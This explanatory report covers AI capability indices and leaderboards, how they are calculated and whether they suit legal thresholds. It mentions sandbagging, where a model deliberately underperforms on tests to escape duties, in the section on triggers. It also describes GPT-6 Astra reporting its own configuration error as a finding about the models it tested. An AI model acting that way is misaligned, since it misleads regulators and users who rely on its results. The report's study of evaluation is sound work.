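# AI capability indices and leaderboards in regulatory thresholds and public perception of risk

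## What a capability score is and what a legal threshold does

An AI capability score summarises in one number how well an AI model performs on tests. Developers publish scores when they release a model, research groups combine them into indices, and websites rank models by them. Legislators who want to regulate the most advanced models need a threshold that determines which models a rule covers. So far they have mostly based it on other measures, chiefly the amount of computation used in training, although a score of general capability is an obvious candidate.

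### Tests, indices and rankings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A composite index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by a benchmark, a composite index or user votes. On WebDev Arena, users vote between web pages made by two models, and the site ranks the models using ratings similar to those in chess.

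Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. If the training data included a web page with a GSM8K problem and its solution, the model may reproduce the solution but still fail on a new problem of the same kind.

Training compute measures an input to a model, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that a common chip, the NVIDIA A100, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion per second. Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

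A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. GSM8K is one example, since GPT-4 already scored 92% on it in March 2023. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error of that gap. The resulting ratio, R, gives a saturation index S = exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its error. The method replaces the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results, so a 400-question test counts as 20. On such a test, if the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, S is about 0.93. If the fifth scores 75%, S is about 0.03.

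Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 14 that reached 0.9. These counts depend on how the index is calculated. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band. A high value can also come from five models bunched together at a low score. The researchers call this stagnation, because the benchmark may start to separate models again once a new kind of model arrives.

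### Why composite indices arose

Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years. In its data on mathematics tests, the version of GPT-4 that scored 92% on GSM8K scored 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school students. By August 2025, GPT-5 scored 91% on the mock AIME. FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems on which GPT-5 scored 27%, left more room to measure improvement. None of the three tests could track progress over the whole period, because each was informative for only part of it.

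Models have also been tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. A composite index uses models tested on more than one benchmark to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty, which lets it compare models that were tested on different ones. Examiners use related methods to compare students who took different exams. With a composite index, policymakers can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale.

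### What a threshold does in law

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule". The rule compares a quantity with a set value, and whoever exceeds it comes under more scrutiny. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. The quantity can describe the company (its head count or revenue), the resources used to make the product (training compute), the product itself (a test result) or its reach (the number of users). Most risks increase gradually, so two models on either side of a threshold may be nearly alike. Legislators accept this because a threshold lets companies know their duties.

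AI policy uses thresholds for two purposes. A scope threshold decides which models or companies a rule covers. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. One such threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

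Legislators can also base a scope threshold on test results. The version of the AI safety bill SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and also models that could reasonably be expected to match the 2024 performance of such a model on common benchmarks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that later amendments replaced the benchmark clause with a training cost threshold of $100 million, and that the governor vetoed the bill.

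Legal thresholds also differ in how much crossing them proves. The US limit on lead in children's products is 100 parts per million, and a toy that tests above it fails, with no further finding needed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its systemic risks. The user count triggers this closer study but does not prove harm by itself.

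Heim and Koessler want training compute to play only this filtering role. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the compute line notifies the regulator and evaluates the model. The results are then compared with capability thresholds, which determine the safeguards the model needs. Precautions that prove unnecessary can lapse. The California report likewise accepts compute at most as an initial filter, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models after training, calls it a useful pre-screen. These sources largely agree that a crude measure may prompt an inquiry but should not decide its outcome.

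Any threshold can cover harmless models, whose developers then pay for unnecessary evaluations, and can miss dangerous ones. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools, such as those that predict protein structure, use roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a compute threshold set for general-purpose models would miss them even if they were dangerous. A threshold based on a general capability index could miss them too. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

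Lowering a threshold means missing fewer dangerous models but raising more false alarms. How much each error matters depends on what the law requires when a model crosses the threshold. If the developer only has to run evaluations, a false alarm uses some staff time and computing, so regulators can set the threshold low. If the model's release is blocked, a false alarm keeps a harmless product off the market, so the threshold has to rest on a measurement much closer to the harm itself. Heim and Koessler likewise conclude that crude measures suit light, provisional duties, but that burdensome, definitive duties call for better ones.

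### How a score gains force

A score can gain influence in three ways. Legislators or regulators can name it in a rule, a developer can rely on it in a safety document that the law makes binding, or it can change what officials and the public believe about AI without any rule being involved.

No known AI statute uses a composite score as a trigger. The EU AI Act comes closest. Under Article 51 in the European Commission's online text, a model is classed as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators assess with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The article sets a numerical threshold only for training compute, so a benchmark result can support a classification, but no particular score decides it. US laws on frontier developers rely on compute and revenue.

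The second route is less direct. Several laws require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A developer that writes an index into its framework may then have to act on the index's value, although no legislator chose the index or the number.

Akhtar and colleagues write that benchmark scores increasingly shape public discourse, investment and policy decisions. They give this as a reason to care about benchmark saturation, but they did not measure that influence. The claim is plausible but needs its own evidence, and such influence is easy to overstate. It helps to ask whether a score cited in a policy debate decides an outcome, counts as one piece of evidence or only shapes opinion.

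### What a trigger needs

Heim and Koessler list six features that make a measure suitable for regulation, and the California report discusses three practical ones: when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A measure used as a legal trigger should, above all, be measurable early, hard to manipulate, stable, related to the harm, and open to challenge.

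Some duties apply before a model exists, so it matters when each measure becomes available. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned model size and amount of data, and so can tighten security before training starts. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release, so a rule on how to handle training data cannot depend on either.

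When no legal duties depend on a capability score, developers have reason to push it up because high scores attract customers. When a high score brings extra duties, a low one saves money, and a developer could arrange for its model to do badly on the test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Heim and Koessler note that a deceptive model might also do it unprompted. Training compute is harder to game because a developer who uses less of it usually ends up with a weaker model. But *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers questions.

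The same model can have different ECI values. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again. The value also depends on the settings used to run the model. In one release of the data, GPT-5 scored 150.00 with medium reasoning effort and 149.63 with high effort, although it did better on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath with high effort. A legal threshold between those two values would have covered GPT-5 only at medium effort, where its mathematics scores were lower.

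The value also has to keep its meaning as technology changes. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations per second it could perform. Commercial computers soon passed the figure, and the government had to revise it repeatedly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that the unit itself eventually became obsolete and that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. The California report therefore recommends that regulators be able to change the metric as well as the number.

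Compute is only weakly related to harm. It tracks a model's prediction error, which tracks capability, which tracks risk, and each link is loose. A capability score avoids the first two links but still relies on the third, which is loose because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Under Recital 111 of the EU Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A general index may be a strong predictor of the first two but not of the third, since a model can be good at many things without being dangerous.

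Finally, a company should be able to contest a result, and outsiders should be able to check one. The California report points to an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Outsiders can in principle check compute, because the firms that rent out chips can see how much a customer uses, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Checking a test result requires access to the model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside evaluators who rarely get more than a few weeks of access and often get only days. It also requires access to the test questions. Making them public lets anyone repeat the test, but the questions can then end up in training data.

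## How composite scores and rankings are calculated

A composite index combines each model's results on several benchmarks into one score. The simplest method is a weighted average, in which the publisher decides how much each benchmark counts. Statistical methods infer the weights from the results. Other leaderboards rank models using people's votes between pairs of answers. The same models can rank differently depending on the method, so a legislator who adopted an index would also be adopting the publisher's choices about how to calculate it.

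### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known weighted averages, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index, in use since November 2026, combines nine tests in four categories, each of which counts for 25% of the score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Test | What models do | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight |
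|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with large sets of source files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
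| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, scored for accuracy (10%) and for avoiding false answers (5%) | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The company runs every model on every test itself, under the same conditions. For most tests, the result is the share of tasks the model gets right on its first attempt, averaged over the repeat runs. The company multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the weighted results. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of language models, gives the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. These scores average 26.05, and the official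 total is 26.0.

A model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Repeat runs average out this variation, but they don't remove the element of chance in which problems were chosen. CritPt has only 40 problems, so each is worth a quarter of an index point, while a correct answer to an AA-Omniscience question adds a three-hundredth of a point for accuracy.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because it produces a rating instead of a percentage. Language models check each piece of work against a list of criteria and also compare work from two models. Artificial Analysis turns the results into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort set to 1,000. It then converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, which gives GPT-5.5 a score of 25%. Because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points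 adds 0.75 points to the index. The company freezes a model's rating when it joins the index, so later entrants do not change it. The company draws the judges from a panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose products the index also ranks. Using a panel is meant to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family.

The index has had nine versions since January 2026. Version 5.0, released in October, dropped four tests that had carried 35% of the weight. Scores also rose slightly in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the leading model, Claude Fable 5, at 60. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 (O'Shei, 2026). That five-point difference reflects different tests as well as better models, so a law that set a threshold of 60 would also have to specify a version of the index.

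The weights depend on what the index is for. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, with weights based on how often each ability appears in that field's work. In the finance and accounting index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30%, twice its share of the main index. Both weightings are reasonable, but neither was chosen with dangerous capabilities in mind.

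### Item response theory

A weighted average needs a result for every model on every test. The data for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have many gaps because they combine Epoch AI's own tests with results published by developers and benchmark creators. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports that the current calculation covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, whereas its general overview gives 41 benchmarks.

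*Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, lists a standard design for linking different exams. One group of students takes test X, another takes test Y, and both answer a shared set of anchor questions. Scores on the anchor questions show how the groups differ in ability, so examiners can tell whether low scores come from a hard test or a weak group. In the ECI, models that have taken several of the same benchmarks provide this link.

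Item response theory (IRT) is the statistical method that puts test-takers and tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. It approaches 100% for much more capable models and 0% for much weaker ones.

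A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models clearly within a narrow range of capability but barely distinguishes between them outside it.

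Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. A computer program starts with guesses, calculates the expected score for each pair of model and benchmark that has a result, and adjusts the values until expected and observed scores agree as closely as possible. Suppose models A and B score 70% and 50% on one benchmark, and only B takes another, scoring 20%. The program estimates that the second benchmark is harder and that A would score above 20% on it. This works only if enough models have been tested on the same benchmarks, which is one reason Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model.

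### Anchors, error bars and refitting

The results alone cannot fix the units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D, and so each expected score, unchanged. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes has no effect either. Epoch AI therefore picks two anchor models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Every other value follows from

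ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

where each C is the capability before rescaling. Other anchors would give other numbers for the same models. Anthropic's own version, the AECI, also adds internal benchmarks, so its values are not comparable with the public ECI.

The anchors are one reason recalculating the index changes old scores. Suppose the unscaled capabilities are 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.65 for GPT-5 and 3.00 for a newer model. The newer model's ECI is then 158.3. If new results raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.75, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition and the newer model drops to 155.3. New results can also change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which affects every model that took it.

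A model's published score can change. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166. A two-point shift can come from new results for the model as well as from refitting. If a legal threshold were set at 165, this shift would change the company's duties, whichever the cause.

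Epoch AI has also changed how it estimates the values. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the older method, which minimised the squared differences between expected and observed scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI calculated error bars by repeating the process on random resamples of the data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the switch to Bayesian statistics, which gives better-justified error bars and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method produces a range of plausible values for each capability, and Epoch AI publishes the average with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the assumptions hold. The two anchor models have no error bars because their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

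The probability distribution in the new method cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. The calculation uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, which keeps changing as the distance shrinks, so replacing 100% with 99.99% instead of 99.9% would change the result.

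### How the order can change

A small example shows the effect of the method. Three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, take four benchmarks. The IRT-style calculation uses benchmark properties already established from many other models' results. Knowledge has a difficulty of −2 and the other three benchmarks 0. Maths has a slope of 3 and the others 1. Each model's capability is the value of C that minimises the sum of the squared differences between its expected and actual scores.

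| Model | Knowledge | Office work | Coding | Maths | Equal weights | Coding counted double | IRT-style capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 0.08 |
| Birch | 80 | 50 | 72 | 54 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 0.11 |
| Cedar | 80 | 50 | 52 | 70 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 0.21 |

Ash leads with equal weights, Birch leads when coding counts double, and Cedar leads in the IRT-style calculation, which reverses the equal-weight order. The order reverses because the maths benchmark has a steep slope. Near a capability of 0, a small gain in capability raises the maths score three times as much as the coding score, so the maths score is more informative and gets more weight. For small differences, the calculation behaves like a weighted average in which maths counts for about 55%. Knowledge counts for only about 8%, because models at this level already score close to 90% on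 it.

The 55% follows from the estimated slopes, which depend on the benchmarks and models in the data. The people who select the benchmarks for such an index therefore influence the weights without setting them directly.

Real rankings change in the same way. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI. Epoch AI also calculates a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks, with their difficulties and slopes taken from the general index. On that version, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Different methods can also put the same model at the top. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Artificial Analysis index, is one of two models that top the ECI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Disputes over order matter most for models with similar scores, and models just above and below a threshold are likely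 to have similar scores.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the benchmark weights that make the models' combined scores differ as much as possible, with the sum of the squared weights fixed at 1. Analysts usually rescale the scores first so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The combined score is the first principal component. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

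When two benchmarks' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the first principal component weights them equally and captures 90% of the variation, so a single number loses little information. If the correlation were 0, the first component would capture only half.

In 2025, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham applied the method to essentially the same data that underlie the ECI. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched the general capability that the ECI measures. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weaker vision and maths, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. These results support the idea of a general factor in benchmark scores, but also show a pattern that one number cannot capture.

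The first component measures general ability only when models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Ash, Birch and Cedar do not show this pattern, because each is strong where the others are weak. Their first component gives positive weights to knowledge and office work but negative weights to coding and maths, so a model's score could fall if it got better at maths.

Standard principal component analysis requires a complete table of scores, so analysts have to estimate missing results or leave out models and benchmarks. An EU study on classifying general-purpose models also uses principal components. This matters for classification because the weights reflect how much models differ and how their scores move together, not how much harm each ability could cause if misused.

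### Pairwise votes

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models without any answer key. It shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It then applies the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a positive strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has twice B's strength, it should win two votes out of three. Leaderboards usually publish ratings on a chess-like scale, where a rating R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400). Putting this into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by s(A) gives

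P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

The expected win rate between two models depends only on the gap between their Elo ratings. A gap of 0 means the higher-rated model has a 50% chance of winning, 100 points mean 64%, 200 points mean 76% and 400 points mean 91%. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads a ranking of interactive 3D scene-building tasks, 67 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5. That lead gives it an expected win rate of about 60%. Sonnet would still win about two comparisons in five, so the lead is less decisive than "first place" suggests.

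A program finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the best estimate of the gap is 70 points. With so few votes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 3 to 144 points. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly. If A beats B two times out of three, and B beats C at the same rate, the ratings imply that A beats C four times out of five. Real votes may not follow this rule, for instance if users who ask about code prefer one model and users who want stories prefer another.

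The Bradley-Terry model is closely related to IRT. If a benchmark question replaces the opponent and a correct answer counts as a win, the win formula becomes the IRT formula without a slope. AA-Briefcase uses a version called Crowd-BT, which also estimates how reliable the judges are. Votes measure what users prefer, and users may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. Developers can also test several variants and publish only the best. The ECI leaves out Elo-style leaderboards because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

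### What the scale means

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, but it acknowledges that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The equal steps come from the curve in the IRT formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, and so does raising it from 88% to 95%. A different curve would give different distances for the same scores.

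*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that benchmark data cannot determine the right distances between models. Other curves can fit the results about as well. The ECI also assumes that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the results can support a ranking of models but not the distances between them. The essay compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. It accepts that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture, since ECI values and simple ranks correlate at about 0.97.

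A threshold at a fixed score mainly requires an index to put models in the right order, which it can do reasonably well even if the distances between scores are arbitrary. But a rule that responds to the speed of progress requires those distances to be meaningful, and they vary with the measure. Another common measure, the time horizon used by the research group METR, is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes successfully half the time. When the ECI was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so progress that looks like a straight line on an ECI chart looks like an exponential curve on a time-horizon chart.

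No point on any of these scales corresponds to a level of harm. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 because Epoch AI assigned it that value. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 of them to calculate a separate Cyber ECI. A regulator who wanted to set a threshold at dangerous hacking ability would have to establish separately what models at each index value can do, and repeat that work as the benchmarks changed.

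### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, tests whether a single scale can be useful despite these problems. Google DeepMind funded it, and two of its five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, work there. The other three, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and David Atanasov, work at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI itself as an independent product to which it has full rights. Google's Gemini models appear in the ranking, so the funding is a potential conflict of interest, although others can check the calculation using the public code.

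The researchers used the IRT formula with average benchmark scores, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They excluded models with three or fewer results and estimated the values by least squares. They set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65.

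A single number per model predicted benchmark scores fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. Some errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images. Using average scores also has the drawback that a benchmark counts twice if someone splits it into two similar halves, although the questions are the same.

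The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 ECI points a year when converted with the two ECI anchors. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, this trend would reach about 165 in October 2026. That month, Mantell and Stewart reported two models at 166 and two others above them. The linear trend therefore predicted scores well for more than a year, although the set of benchmarks changed during that time.

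The researchers also estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year, though the estimates ranged from 1 to 50 depending on the family of models they used. If 6 is right, after two years a developer could reach the same score with a thirty-sixth of the compute. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it once covered.

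### Testing for acceleration

Ho and colleagues also asked whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Their method uses a computer to fit two connected straight lines to the leading models' scores, including the point where the lines meet. It then divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one and reports an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a set value.

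The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the correct answer. When the rate of progress doubled for all models and noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise was the main obstacle: raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The researchers then simulated steady progress with no acceleration. The method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. They conclude that the method can flag a possible acceleration for further study but needs supporting evidence. If a law used it as an automatic trigger, it would raise a false alarm in more than a third of cases where progress was steady.

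On the real data, the best meeting point was April 2024. The rate of increase rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the 2 that the researchers required. They note that METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

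*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers another explanation. Many new benchmarks also appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The index may therefore have come to favour the new models' strengths, making steady progress look faster. METR's task set could have the same flaw, because it combines short tasks with longer ones that seem to separate models more sharply. The two measures would then share an error, so neither would confirm the other.

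The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive. One way to compare the explanations is to follow a single benchmark over the whole period, since its questions stay the same. One such benchmark, WeirdML, showed no acceleration in 2024. That fits the essay's explanation, but WeirdML covers only one kind of problem, and its shallow slope makes changes harder to see. A stronger test would run old and new models on the same broad set of tasks.

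## What a single capability score leaves out

A composite index works best when the abilities it combines rise together, and they largely do. A model that beats another at maths usually beats it at coding and factual questions too. But models with the same score can differ in which tasks they do well, how reliably they do them and whether they cheat. Some of these differences affect the harm a model could enable, which is the main reason legislators care about capability.

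### The case for one number

When results on many tests rise and fall together, one underlying factor explains much of the variation. If each of ten tests has a correlation of 0.7 with every other, the first principal component captures (1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10, or 73%, of the variation. AI benchmarks seem to share a factor of roughly this strength. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability value, and these values explained 71% to 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with enough results.

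They also compared their capability values with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in time horizons. Most single benchmarks explained less. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining many tests cancels out some of the peculiarities of each, which is a good reason to prefer an index to any one benchmark.

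Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model and say they chose it for simplicity. Some of what a single score misses is systematic, such as the "Claudiness" described earlier. Google's models show the opposite pattern, with Gemini models doing better than predicted on the image benchmark GeoBench and Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers train their models for different strengths.

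### Models with nearly equal scores

The common factor looks strongest when the data include both very weak and very strong models. In one release of Epoch AI's data, no model with an ECI below 134 solved more than 2% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5, at about 150, solved 25% to 27%. The index predicts maths ability well over that range, but much less well within a narrow band such as 141.8 to 144.3, where the same release lists seven results from four models at different settings.

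| Model and setting | ECI | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, medium effort | 141.89 | not listed | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 141.96 | 78% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 142.50 | 78% | 10% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 143.53 | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 144.11 | 87% | 20% |
| o3, medium effort | 144.14 | not listed | 10% |
| o3, high effort | 144.25 | 84% | 10% |

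In this band, the correlation between ECI and FrontierMath scores is about −0.4. Seven results are too few to show that models with higher ECI scores are worse at maths, but they show that the index is a poor guide to performance on difficult maths when models have similar scores. A legal threshold at an ECI of 144 would have covered o3 and missed o4-mini, which solved nearly twice as many FrontierMath problems.

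Newer models are also better at some subjects than others. On Lee's subject versions of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering. At the recent rate of about 13 points a year, that six-point difference equals almost half a year of progress. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall but did poorly at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, cybersecurity and chip design.

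### Performance at real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The researchers graded the output by the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 65% means the output met 65% of those criteria, and only a score of 100% would make it safe to hand the task over to a model.

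Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, both averaging 65%. The models handled well-defined work such as data analysis better than work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A reader who checked only whether the experiment ran and the report was complete might miss the error.

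In November 2026, Hong reported on six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the ECI with roughly equal values. None of the six met the employee standard, so even the highest ECI values were not evidence that a model could replace an employee at this work.

The October round covered only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so its averages are imprecise. A model that meets every criterion on two tasks where its rival meets none gains 18 points over that rival in the average.

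Other tests of realistic work give lower absolute results. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Performance is low but rising quickly, as the best agent succeeded on 2.5% when the test was launched.

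A composite index can hide low absolute performance even when it includes realistic work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 led AA-Briefcase but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. AA-Briefcase enters the Artificial Analysis index as an Elo rating, which compares models with one another, so the best model can earn a high rating while fully completing very few tasks.

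### Reliability

Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on one attempt. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer easy questions. The researchers work at Google, and one of them, Samuel Albanie, also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper.

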